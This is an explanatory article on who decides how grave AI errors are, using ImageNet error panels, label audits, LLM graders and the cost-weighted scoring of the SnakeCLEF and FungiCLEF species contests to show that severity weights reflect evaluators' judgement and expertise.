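# Who decides which AI errors are grave when evaluators lack domain expertise

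## Three separate decisions behind a severity score

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by counting its errors. They run the system on a set of inputs, such as photographs or exam questions, and compare each output with an answer key, the answers they treat as correct. The error rate is the share of outputs that do not match. It is easy to compute and to compare across systems, but it weights every error equally, so a wrong publication date counts as much as an invented court ruling.

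Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, compared 21 language models on 10,000 factual questions and found that two of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate of 0.586. Graders also scored the severity of each error on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (outright fabrication). Toward the top of the scale, with each additional point of severity, errors at least that severe became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral. A larger share of DeepSeek's more serious errors therefore lay near the top. These figures are imprecise because the human graders saw only about 35 answers per model, but exact figures aren't needed to show that two systems can have the same error rate and differ in how much damage their errors do.

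Most people can tell that an invented court ruling is worse than a wrong date, but many errors are harder to rank. It takes a domain expert, someone trained in the field the output is about, to judge whether it matters that a chatbot left out a particular blood test or put the wrong reagent into a synthesis. Most people who evaluate AI systems trained in other fields. For much of the systems' output, they are non-expert overseers, who must judge work they could not have done themselves.

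A severity score combines three separate decisions. Somebody decides that an output is wrong. Somebody assigns the error to a severity tier, which is a named level such as minor or major. And somebody sets the severity weight, the number that determines how much an error in that tier counts toward the total.

Different people often make these three decisions. Under *LQM* (2026), a scheme for grading machine translations, human annotators mark the faulty words and choose the tier, but the weights (1 for minor, 5 for major, 25 for critical) come from a scheme that Lommel and colleagues published in 2014. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model finds the errors and rates each from 1 to 4, and the contest's guidelines supply the cut-off that makes errors rated 3 or higher major. Experts set the weights in *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation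 using Large Language Models* (2025), where two mathematics teachers rated each category of error in computer-written exercises from 1 to 5. Their ratings became the weights, so every error in the category "unsolvable problem" has the same weight.

Even the most basic of these decisions, whether an output is wrong at all, depends on who evaluates it. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists and a model developer examined 68 answers that a language model gave about the scientists' own papers. Of the 49 labels they used to describe what they found, 20 were used by both, 14 only by the developer and 15 only by the scientists. In an answer about testing a microphone array, a scientist noticed a mistake in the sequence of tests, where the developer had recorded only missing detail. Experts also missed errors. Of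 ten other scientists, one noticed invented citation details when reading without a checklist, and eight found them when using one.

### Obvious errors and harmful errors

Studies use the word "severity" for two different properties. One is how obvious the mistake would be to an informed person. Graders who use this meaning reserve the worst tier for blunders that no competent system should make. The other is what happens if someone acts on the error. Doctors rate harm in this second sense in NOHARM, a test of medical advice.

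An error can be harmful without being obvious. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent to give a child "1 tbsp" of a liquid medicine when the label has "1 tsp". The sentence reads well, and the advice page *using liquid medicines* lists both abbreviations among those that parents may meet when they measure a dose. But a tablespoon holds about three teaspoons. According to U.S. Pharmacist (2015), mix-ups over units and measuring devices can give a child two or three times the recommended dose, and the paediatrician Ian Paul warned there that in infants and toddlers a small error, repeated over several doses, "can quickly become toxic." If the chatbot had recommended an implausibly large dose, the mistake would have been far more obvious and therefore far less likely to hurt anyone.

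In *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) tried to measure the two properties separately. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rate 1,000 English–German sentence pairs, half of them with planted translation errors, on two five-point scales, one for obviousness and one for the harm an unnoticed error could do. The two ratings were largely independent. This is weaker support than the spoon example, because GPT-4o had also planted many of the errors and no person rated their severity.

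Severity scales can also differ in whether they treat an obvious error as mild or grave. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, grade the mistakes that computers make when they transcribe scanned text. A language model rates each wrong character by how far it stops a reader from noticing and repairing the error, and the top level is described as "Reads perfectly, is false, no signal". Writing "strategicallv" for "strategically" scores only 0.25 out of 1, because any reader can repair it. Misreading the acronym AGFD as ACFD changes the name of an agency, and nothing on the page lets a reader correct it. A scale that reserves its worst tier for blunders would instead rate the more obvious error as more severe. A report of "few severe errors" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the graders defined severity.

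Judging an error's consequences takes domain knowledge, such as how the drug acts or what the missed test would have shown. How obvious an error is also depends on who is reading, though judging this can seem to take less knowledge. A pharmacist would probably catch the tablespoon error at a glance.

### From errors to a score

Once every error has a tier and every tier a weight, the score is a sum over tiers of weight times number of errors:

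$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} w_t \, n_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of errors in tier $t$ and $w_t$ is that tier's weight. A lower total is better.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A makes 10 minor errors, and Model B makes 3 minor errors and 1 grave one. If a minor error weighs 1 and a grave error weighs $w$, A scores 10 and B scores $3 + w$, so B does better only when $w$ is below 7. Nothing in the answers determines whether $w$ should be 5 or 25, so whoever sets the weight decides which model ranks higher.

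The other two decisions can change the result as well, as the table shows. It borrows the weights from *LQM*.

| What the evaluator does with B's grave error | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to notice it | 10 | 3 | B |
| Counts it like any other error (weight 1) | 10 | 4 | B |
| Puts it in the "major" tier (weight 5) | 10 | 8 | B |
| Puts it in the "critical" tier (weight 25) | 10 | 28 | A |

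An evaluator who cannot recognise the grave error will rank B first whatever the weights are, so choosing the weights carefully cannot make up for the lack of an expert at the earlier stage.

Refusing to weight errors does not avoid the problem either, since a plain count is a weighting in which everything weighs 1. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, makes this exact with a more general formula, the expected cost. Every combination of true class $i$ and decision $j$ gets its own cost $c_{ij}$, and the score is the average cost over all $N$ cases:

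$$EC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij} N_{ij}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of cases of class $i$ that received decision $j$. The ordinary error rate is what remains when every wrong decision costs 1 and every right one costs 0.

Weighting errors by severity can change which program scores better. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a tumour, and missing one counts 20 times as much as a false alarm. A program that misses 2 tumours and raises 15 false alarms makes 17 errors, while one that answers "no tumour" for everybody makes 10. The second program is useless but has the lower error rate. Weighting the errors gives it a total of 200, against 55 for the first. Ferrer advises setting these weights with experts in the task. Where nobody knows the weights or can estimate them, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image-analysis software, suggests reporting the results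 for each class separately, which in effect leaves the weighting to the reader.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

The following example illustrates four standard measures for checking a grader against experts. Experts find a grave error in 10 of 100 answers. A language-model grader, a model that scores another model's output in place of a person, flags 8 answers, 6 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the grave errors that the grader found, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. It is easy to raise one without the other. For example, a grader that flags all 100 answers has perfect recall but a precision of 0.10.

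F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower number. The grader's F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67, while flagging everything would score only 0.18. F1 includes a severity judgement, because a missed grave error lowers it as much as a false alarm does. Ferrer describes the general version, F-beta, in which a miss counts beta squared times as much as a false alarm. With a beta of 2, one miss weighs as much as four false alarms.

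Kappa measures how much independent raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Zero means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The grader and the experts agree on 94 of the 100 answers (6 that both flag and 88 that neither does). But the experts flag 10% of answers and the grader 8%, so two raters flagging at random at those rates would agree on 83.6%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with the experts on 90 of the 100 answers but have a kappa of zero.

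Grave errors are usually rare, so this gap between raw agreement and kappa matters a good deal. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an extreme case, in which eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item with a kappa of 0.027 because nearly all their ratings fell into a single category. The 97% is therefore poor evidence that the raters could tell the categories apart, though the low kappa doesn't necessarily mean they were careless.

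The verbal labels for kappa also deserve some suspicion. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents two rival scales, and the 0.63 above is "substantial" on one and "moderate" on the other. Even a perfect kappa doesn't establish that the raters are right, since two people who both mistake a tablespoon for a teaspoon still agree.

### What an evaluator without expertise can do

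Such an evaluator can hire experts, ask lay people, ask a model, or fix a rule in advance.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared experts, lay people and GPT-4 as evaluators of the same material. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two chatbot answers to 25 prompts in their own field. Lay people and GPT-4, then a common choice of grader, compared the same answers. The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, which sets a modest ceiling for GPT-4's agreement with them. GPT-4 agreed with them 64% and 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Lay people agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields, so an evaluator who checked the model only against lay people would have been wrongly reassured. One psychologist called an answer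 harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms, and GPT-4 tended to overlook problems of that sort.

Models have improved a lot since then, and newer ones do well where any fluent reader can check the result. When Nguyen and Zang ranked transcription errors by their model's severity ratings, the top tenth accounted for 81 to 92% as much damage as the top tenth in the readers' own ranking. Where to draw the line between tiers is less settled. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) compares models as translation graders and reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 6 major errors per passage, roughly six times the experts' rate, while Kimi-K2 marked 0.7. The choice of grader there determines how bad an error must be to count as major. In an audit of answers scored as moderately wrong, Wang also found that model graders had overstated severity more often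 than human raters, in 33.5% of cases compared with 13.7%.

Lay people are the natural judges of how an error strikes an ordinary reader, but their rankings vary with the experimental set-up. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 university students to rate image descriptions with one planted mistake each. The students marked a wrong gender down most, then a wrong clothing colour, then a wrong age. In a similar experiment in 2020, van Miltenburg and colleagues found that crowd workers rated colour errors the worst. Neither study required specialist knowledge. When a task does require it, lay people may do better with help. Sandwiching experiments test this by having them oversee a model that knows more than they do, then checking the result against expert answers.

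A rule fixed in advance takes almost no effort to apply and gives the same result every time. It still depends on someone's judgement, but that judgement was made earlier and usually about other material. *LQM*, for example, gives a critical error a weight of 25 whether it appears in a tourist brochure or a drug leaflet.

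## ImageNet: machine-learning researchers grade mistakes about animals and objects

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used for more than a decade to compare image classifiers. In its most popular version, every picture belongs to one of 1,000 classes, such as "bagel", "suspension bridge" and "horned viper". A classifier names one class for each test picture, and its accuracy is the share of names that match the answer key. By 2022 the best classifiers matched the key on about 90% of the pictures, and it had become hard to tell how many of the remaining mismatches were classifier errors and how many were errors in the key.

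In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that one strong classifier made. The five of them, all machine-learning researchers, decided both whether the classifier was wrong and how serious each error was.

### Reviewing 676 mistakes

The classifier was ViT-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. The panel scored it against a broader answer key, which Shankar and colleagues had made in 2020 for 20,000 of the test pictures. The key lists several labels for a picture that shows several things, so either "ox" or "barn" is correct for an ox beside a barn. ViT-3B still gave 676 answers that were not in the key. The five panel members reviewed these themselves instead of using crowd workers, because earlier studies had found that non-experts struggle to judge such cases.

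For 221 of the 676, no one had previously judged the classifier's answer, and all five panelists examined each one. They built a review tool that showed the picture, the classifier's answer and its confidence, the accepted labels, and any labels that earlier reviewers had rejected. They also used a labelling guide from Shankar's group, image search, and other test pictures in a class to see what the class covered. In one case the classifier had answered "cab" for a car whose only taxi-like feature was its yellow colour. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found that taxis there were the same model with the same style of licence plate, so the classifier was right.

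When the five panelists disagreed, they discussed the picture and let the minority argue its case. A majority then decided, and a tie counted as "unclear". The discussion mattered because one panelist sometimes noticed evidence the other four had missed.

This first round cleared 140 answers. The panel then went through the remaining 536 again to sort and grade them, and reversed more of the earlier verdicts along the way. In the end 298 of the 676 were not clear mistakes, because the answer was right or debatable or the original label was itself faulty. That left 378. (A flow chart in the same paper gives 294 and 382, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

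About 78% of the 378 mistakes were fine-grained errors, or confusions between similar classes. These include cases where the picture showed something outside the 1,000 classes and the classifier chose a lookalike, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. In another 14%, the classifier seemed to have relied on the surroundings, as when it labeled a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer as "desktop computer". The panel rated about 41% of the 378 mistakes as major and the rest as minor.

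### What counted as major

Vasudevan and colleagues grade the severity of a mistake by how obvious it is, not by how much harm it could cause. They define a major mistake as one that "a human who understands the class definitions would find obviously incorrect", and a minor mistake as one that the same person would probably also call wrong, but with less confidence.

In one of the panel's examples, lumps of dough look a little like jigsaw pieces, and the classifier labeled the picture "jigsaw puzzle". The panel called this mistake major, since even an untrained person would be more likely to see dough. In another example, the classifier mistook one large white dog, a kuvasz, for another, a Great Pyrenees, and the panel called the mistake minor.

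A dog breeder would probably reverse the two ratings, because selling a kuvasz as a Great Pyrenees would anger a customer, while nobody is likely to act on the belief that dough is a jigsaw puzzle. A zoologist might care about neither error, since all dogs belong to one species, and worry instead about another example in the paper's appendix, where the classifier called a horned viper a hognose snake. Horned vipers are dangerously venomous, while hognose snakes are mostly harmless to people. The panel rated that error minor, but it rated calling a whippet an Italian greyhound a major error.

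These ratings are consistent with the definition, but they depend heavily on who the imagined "human who understands the class definitions" is. A herpetologist understands "horned viper" well enough to find the hognose answer obviously incorrect, but somebody who has read a one-line description of each snake may not. The panelists could only imagine a person who knew roughly as much about snakes as they did.

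The five reviewers acknowledged that they "are not world experts on dog or animal species", though they thought their assessments were at least as good as the original labels. They published every rating so that others could disagree. They don't report how often they agreed on a tier before discussing it, so it is hard to say how well another panel would reproduce the 41%. When they sampled 100 of ViT-3B's errors on a second set of pictures, collected in the same way as the first, they found 53 real mistakes and rated 41.5% of those major. This suggests that they applied a consistent standard, though a zoologist might not share it.

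### Animals, objects and the 68 worst errors

Shankar's group had also asked people to label 1,000 of the pictures. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the best of those people with the updated key, alongside ViT-3B and a second classifier, Greedy Soups.

| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

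The best human was about as accurate as the classifiers on objects but clearly worse on organisms. So people without specialist training are least reliable on the classes with most of the fine distinctions, and there is little reason to expect them to grade errors on those classes better than they identify the animals. The figures in the organism column are also accurate only if the answer key is right about the organisms, which turned out to be doubtful.

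The panel built a small test called ImageNet-M from the pictures on which ViT-3B made its 155 major mistakes. It ran three more classifiers on those pictures and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four classifiers made a major mistake. The panel wanted a test on which a good classifier could reasonably score 100%, without disputes about borderline cases. It then tried newer classifiers that it had not used to choose the pictures, and the best of them got 42 of the 68 right.

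The panel never assigned numerical severity weights, but a test made only from major errors in effect gives minor ones a weight of zero. Severity also depends on the answer as well as the picture, so a future classifier could give a less absurd wrong answer on one of the 68 images and lose just as much credit. Vasudevan and colleagues imagine one classifier that gets 40 right and makes only minor mistakes on the rest, and another that gets 55 right and makes only major ones. The first might be better for some uses, even though the second would score higher. They therefore advise people to inspect each mistake on ImageNet-M and not to use the test mainly for ranking classifiers.

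### Ecologists check the answer key

While the panel was grading the classifier's answers that differed from the key, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had specialists check the key itself. They recruited 20 experts with at least graduate-level training in a group of animals. For example, two postdoctoral primate researchers and a zookeeper checked the primate pictures. Together, the experts examined all 13,450 test pictures in the 269 wild-animal classes.

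They found that 12.3% of the pictures did not show the animal on the label. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in a few classes it exceeded 90%:

| Class | Pictures with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% |
| Rock crab | 96% |
| Tailed frog | 96% |
| Kit fox | 92% |
| Horned viper | 60% |

ImageNet's creators collected pictures through image search and asked members of the public to confirm them, without consulting wildlife experts. Some of the resulting labels are wrong. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and most of the pictures in its class show the young of other species. About half the pictures labeled "leaf beetle" are wrong, mostly because they show some other beetle sitting on a leaf. The black-footed ferret is an endangered, nocturnal animal, but nearly all the pictures in its class show pet ferrets indoors.

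The panel's method could not have uncovered most of this, because it looked only at pictures where a classifier's label differed from the key. A pet ferret labelled "black-footed ferret" by both would never have come up. The panelists also gave the test pictures priority over the dictionary description when defining each class. That is a sensible way to learn how ImageNet uses the label "bakery", but anyone who learns "black-footed ferret" that way will learn to recognise a pet. The panel then merged weasels, polecats, minks and black-footed ferrets into a single class, so confusing them no longer counted as an error. This was probably the fairest way to score classifiers against a bad key, but a conservationist trying to count the last wild ferrets would call the same confusion grave.

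The audit also suggests that the snake pictured in the panel's viper example may not have been a horned viper. Besides the 60% error rate, the experts noticed that the classes "horned viper" and "hognose snake" both list "sand viper" as a synonym.

Luccioni and Rolnick's experts worked independently and agreed fairly often, scoring 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. When they split evenly, the original label stood, so the 12.3% is if anything a little low. The experts earned about $50 an hour, and the whole job cost nearly $10,000, or roughly 75 cents a picture, which seems cheap for a test that so many papers rely on.

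The experts could not settle every case, and they found 11.5% of the classes unclear. One explained that a katydid may or may not count as a "cricket", depending on the definition. The experts judged only whether each label was right, not how serious the errors were. The audit also left out domestic breeds, so its experts did not check labels such as "kuvasz".

### Automating the panel

Reviewing hundreds of pictures by committee is slow, and two committees may disagree. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) replaced the committee with a program and ran it on 962 classifiers. For each prediction that doesn't match the labels, the program runs a fixed series of checks and stops at the first one that succeeds.

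| Check | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Do the two classes overlap, or is the answer another acceptable label? | No error |
| Do both classes belong to the same hand-made group of lookalikes? | Minor |
| Does the picture seem to show a lookalike from outside the 1,000 classes? | Minor |
| Did the 2022 panel list the picture as an untypical specimen? | Explainable |
| Do the two classes often appear together in other pictures? | Explainable |
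| None of these | Severe "model failure" |

The program checks the mildest explanations first, so an error with several possible explanations always gets the least severe one. The grades therefore depend heavily on 161 groups of lookalikes, which the researchers drew up by hand, guided by whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse the members. Once it had the classifiers' answers, the program took a day or less to run on a single graphics card.

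Peychev and colleagues compared the program's categories with the panel's for ViT-3B's 378 mistakes. The program left 62 mistakes unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73% of the rest. The researchers reviewed the 85 disagreements and thought the panel was clearly right in only 32, but they were judging their own program.

This comparison concerns the type of error, and agreement on severity must be much worse. The program counts every confusion within a group of lookalikes as minor. Yet the panel classed 36 of the 68 pictures in ImageNet-M, which contains only major errors, as fine-grained failures. For example, the program groups whippets with Italian greyhounds, so it treats confusing them as minor, but the panel called that confusion major.

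Across the 962 classifiers, the more accurate ones had a smaller share of severe failures, and Peychev and colleagues conclude that plain accuracy remains a useful measure of progress. The 2022 panel had found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major errors first, but it had only two classifiers to compare, so the larger study is better evidence of a trend. That trend, though, is that the remaining mistakes of good classifiers are increasingly ones a lay person might make too. This is somewhat reassuring for people using a photo-sorting app, but very little help to a forager. The program counts confusions within a group as minor errors, and its group for fungi contains both *Gyromitra*, a genus with deadly members, and the edible hen-of-the-woods. Its group for snakes includes the Indian cobra, the green mamba and the garter snake. Some contest organisers, by contrast, set explicit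 penalties for dangerous confusions.

### Distance in a class hierarchy

An older way to automate severity needs no groups of lookalikes. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words arranged in a tree, in which "maple" and "oak" might sit under "tree", and "tree" under "plant". To grade a mistake, one finds the lowest point in the tree that lies above both the right class and the predicted one, called their lowest common ancestor, and measures its height. Mistaking a maple for an oak then scores low and mistaking it for a rocket scores high. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) averages this height over a classifier's mistakes:

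$$\text{mean severity} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} h\big(\mathrm{LCA}(y_i, \hat{y}_i)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of misclassified pictures, $y_i$ the true class, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted class, and $h$ the height of their lowest common ancestor. The scale is roughly logarithmic because the number of classes under a node grows exponentially with its height.

When severity is averaged over mistakes alone, a classifier can appear to improve by making more mild mistakes. Suppose it makes 10 mistakes with an average height of 6. If it then makes 10 additional mistakes of height 1, the average falls to 3.5, even though all the original mistakes remain. In an extreme example from *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023), a classifier that gets every picture wrong but always names a similar class scores better than one whose only mistake is to call a maple a rocket. In practice, according to *No Cost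 Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021), methods that seemed to make mistakes milder had largely just added mild ones.

If the average instead covers all pictures, with correct answers counted as zero, it mostly reflects the number of mistakes, as *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) points out, and accuracy already measures that.

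Even a perfect average would depend on the judgement of the people who compiled WordNet, who were organising English vocabulary. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the WordNet tree matched their own categories only loosely. They rated 81% of errors between classes with the same parent as fine-grained, but also 54% of errors at a distance of three steps. "Goblet" and "vase" are easy to confuse but are four steps apart. Peychev and colleagues rejected WordNet as a basis for their groups because it often places lookalikes far apart and very different things close together.

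A biologist's tree of life would be a more principled way to grade errors, but it measures ancestry. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts found many millipedes and furry caterpillars among the images labeled "centipede", and remark that centipedes are about as closely related to either as humans are to fish. Confusing them is an enormous error on an evolutionary scale, though most people would call it a small one.

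### Species recognition in 2025 and 2026

*BioBench* (2025) gives further reason not to trust ImageNet on wildlife. It compares 46 vision models on ImageNet and on three ecology tasks, including identifying rare species. Among models that score above 75% on ImageNet, a higher ImageNet score no longer predicts a better result on the ecology tasks.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tried to correct ImageNet's labels in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelling 625 of the 1,000 classes. They left out most wild animals that are hard to tell apart, because labelling them takes specialist knowledge. Even on the easier classes, GPT-4o's deficit against the best conventional classifier shrank from about 14 percentage points to 8 under the new labels. The researchers then showed their annotators a set of pictures on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels. In about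 half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

Later in the year, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) extended the work to all 1,000 classes in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The seven annotators were still not wildlife experts, though they looked species up on iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs. The team included some dog enthusiasts, but none of these studies consulted a breeder.

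One of their corrections concerns another "horned viper", which was really a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake that has evolved to look almost identical. The annotators worked this out by running a reverse image search and tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, rather than from the snake's appearance. Like the panel with its taxi, they reached the right answer through evidence outside the picture, which in this case led them to somebody who knew snakes. A reverse image search won't work for a photograph with no history online.

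Researchers who test species recognition directly also have to decide whether a vague answer is an error. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) compares models on 20,212 pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. SpeciesNet answered "rabbit and hare family" for 2,609 of the pictures, and DeepFaune has a single label for all squirrels. A strict score counts such answers as wrong, and the study adds a like-for-like score that allows for differences in vocabulary. In Britain, where grey squirrels have displaced red ones across most of the country, the answer "squirrel" is correct but nearly useless to a surveyor. *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) is more lenient and merges all bears into "bear", so mistaking one species of bear for another can't count as an error.

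*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) scores models at every rank from kingdom to species instead of choosing a single level of detail. Readers can then see how far down a model is reliable and decide for themselves which rank matters. BioCLIP-2, a specialist model, names the right species 54.5% of the time when choosing among roughly 100,000.

A perfect score may not be possible at that level because some species look identical in a single photograph. In *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018*, which covers a 2018 contest between 19 plant-recognition systems and nine expert botanists, Goëau, Bonnet and Joly (2025) note that a picture usually holds too little information to determine the species with certainty, and that even the best experts sometimes disagree.

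## Snake and mushroom contests: organisers set a price for dangerous confusions

SnakeCLEF and FungiCLEF, like the 2018 contest between plant-recognition systems and botanists, are part of LifeCLEF, a yearly series of competitions in which computer programs identify wildlife. The programs have to name the species of a snake or mushroom from photographs and details such as where it was found. In 2023 the organisers of both contests began to give heavier penalties for confusions that could injure someone. They judged severity by possible harm, whereas the ImageNet panel had graded mistakes by how obvious they were.

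Snakebite kills or disables more than half a million people a year, according to Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, and many venomous snakes have harmless lookalikes. Kraits, for example, are easy to confuse with wolfsnakes, which have no venom.

The organisers sort all species into dangerous and harmless, and the penalty for a wrong answer depends on which group the true species and the named species are in. FungiCLEF has one score for poison confusions alone and a combined score that also adds 1 point for every wrong species. Lower is better on every score.

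| Confusion | SnakeCLEF | FungiCLEF, poison only | FungiCLEF, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless species taken for another harmless one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless species taken for a dangerous one | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dangerous species taken for another dangerous one | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous species taken for a harmless one | 5 | 100 | 101 |

### Who chose the numbers

The organisers chose the penalties for dangerous confusions. Three of the four people who wrote the SnakeCLEF overview work in cybernetics, and the fourth, Andrew Durso, is a biologist. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, by Picek, Šulc and two other computer-vision researchers, introduced the mushroom penalties. The mycologist Jacob Heilmann-Clausen had co-written the 2022 mushroom overview, and Isabelle Bolon, who has studied how communities and health workers deal with snakebite, had co-written the snake overviews of 2021 and 2022,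 but neither co-wrote the papers that introduced the penalties. No toxicologist or physician did either, and the organisers don't mention consulting one.

For snakes, Picek and colleagues assume that a single antivenom works against every venomous species and does no harm to a healthy person. A needless injection then only wastes antivenom, while a missed venomous bite may kill, so the second error should carry a higher penalty. They admit that both assumptions are false. Hundreds of antivenoms exist, and a needless dose can cause a severe allergic reaction or even death, although patients are more often harmed by not getting antivenom they need. They chose the penalties to illustrate the difference between the errors, and "do not claim the selected costs reflect the risks in a practical scenario". They write that realistic penalties would depend on the venom, the antivenom's price and side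 effects, and the patient.

The penalties don't quite follow even from the pretence that a universal antivenom exists. Such an antivenom would treat cobra and viper bites equally well, yet confusing the two snakes carries twice the penalty of confusing two harmless ones.

The mushroom organisers explain less. On their task page, ImageCLEF's *FungiCLEF 2023*, they ask for programs that minimise the danger to human life. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024), who use the same penalties in *FungiTastic*, a later collection of mushroom photographs, point out that eating a poisonous mushroom can be lethal, while throwing away an edible one means at worst "an empty basket". That is a good reason to penalise one error more than the other, but it would equally justify a penalty of 20 or 10,000 instead of 100.

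The lists of dangerous species are less clearly sourced. The SnakeCLEF organisers mark each of their 1,784 species as a "medically important venomous snake" or not. They cite field guides and a reptile database for the number of dangerous species in some regions, but give no source for the individual marks. The mushroom records come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, where experts verify the species. *FungiTastic* also labels each species as poisonous or not, and counts inedible species as poisonous because they too can make people seriously ill. Picek and colleagues thank six mycologists from the Danish Mycological Society for their expertise, but don't say who decided which species were toxic.

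### Equal accuracy, different cost

Suppose two classifiers each name 90 of 100 specimens correctly. Classifier A mistakes nine harmless specimens for other harmless species and one dangerous specimen for a harmless one. Classifier B never misses a dangerous specimen, but mistakes ten harmless ones for dangerous ones.

| | Accuracy | SnakeCLEF costs | FungiCLEF combined costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14 | 9 × 1 + 1 × 101 = 110 |
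| Classifier B | 90% | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

A beats B under the snake contest's penalties but loses to B under the mushroom contest's. B overtakes A once the penalty for A's single dangerous mistake exceeds 11 points.

### Did the costs change real rankings?

FungiCLEF 2023 is the clearest case of contest organisers setting a penalty for dangerous confusions. Four teams submitted programs for the final test on 45,021 observations (an observation is one specimen, often with several photographs).

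| Team | Wrong species | Poisonous taken for edible | Poison cost | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meng18 | 24.9% | 5.3% | 0.153 | 0.403 |
| word2vector | 38.0% | 9.7% | 0.268 | 0.648 |
| stefanwolf | 41.7% | 6.7% | 0.194 | 0.611 |
| SSSAMMMM | 46.7% | 15.5% | 0.412 | 0.879 |

The third column is a share of the poisonous specimens only, and the costs are averages per observation. One program was best on every measure. Of the next two teams, word2vector named more species correctly than stefanwolf but had the higher combined cost. The published rates imply that about 2.5% of the specimens were poisonous, and that word2vector's program called roughly 110 poisonous mushrooms edible and stefanwolf's about 76. In the combined cost, that difference of about 34 mushrooms outweighed word2vector's more than 1,600 additional correct answers.

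The 2023 organisers also scored the programs for a different user, a biologist looking for species new to the collection. The penalty was 10 points for overlooking a new species and 0.1 for wrongly flagging a known one as new. Word2vector was ahead again, with a penalty score of 2.94 against 3.63. Which program is better therefore depends on whether the user wants to eat the mushrooms or find new species.

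*Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, by Picek, Šulc and Matas, reports that three different teams led on plain error, the penalty for confusing poisonous and edible mushrooms, and the two combined. The combined score decided the contest, and the winning team, IES, was fourth on plain error. This is weaker evidence, because a team's best score on each measure could come from a different program. The final ranking also used only about a fifth of the 22,412 test observations, so one poisonous mushroom taken for edible added about 0.022 to a program's average. IES won by only 0.045, the equivalent of about two such mistakes. Weighting rare errors heavily makes a score noisy, especially when the test set is small.

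The snake contest produced a similar reversal in 2023, though against a different measure. The team BBracke had the best macro F1, at 61.4% to word2vector's 53.6%. Macro F1 averages F1 over species, so a rare snake counts as much as a common one. But word2vector won with a total penalty of 908 points, against 1,409 for BBracke. Nearly all of the difference came from India, and BBracke's penalty was slightly lower in Central America.

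### Over-predicting danger

An entrant who wants a low score should sometimes make the program name a species that it considers unlikely. Suppose a program gives a photograph a probability $p$ of showing a krait and $1-p$ of showing a wolfsnake. Answering "krait" has an expected cost of $2(1-p)$, and answering "wolfsnake" one of $5p$. "Krait" is the cheaper answer when

$$2(1-p) < 5p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 0.29.$$

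With the combined mushroom penalties, the same calculation gives $2(1-p) < 101p$, which lowers the threshold to about 2%. A program tuned to those penalties will call a mushroom poisonous even when it estimates a 97% probability that the mushroom is edible. Most foragers would probably want this, but a map of poisonous species based on the program's output would be very misleading.

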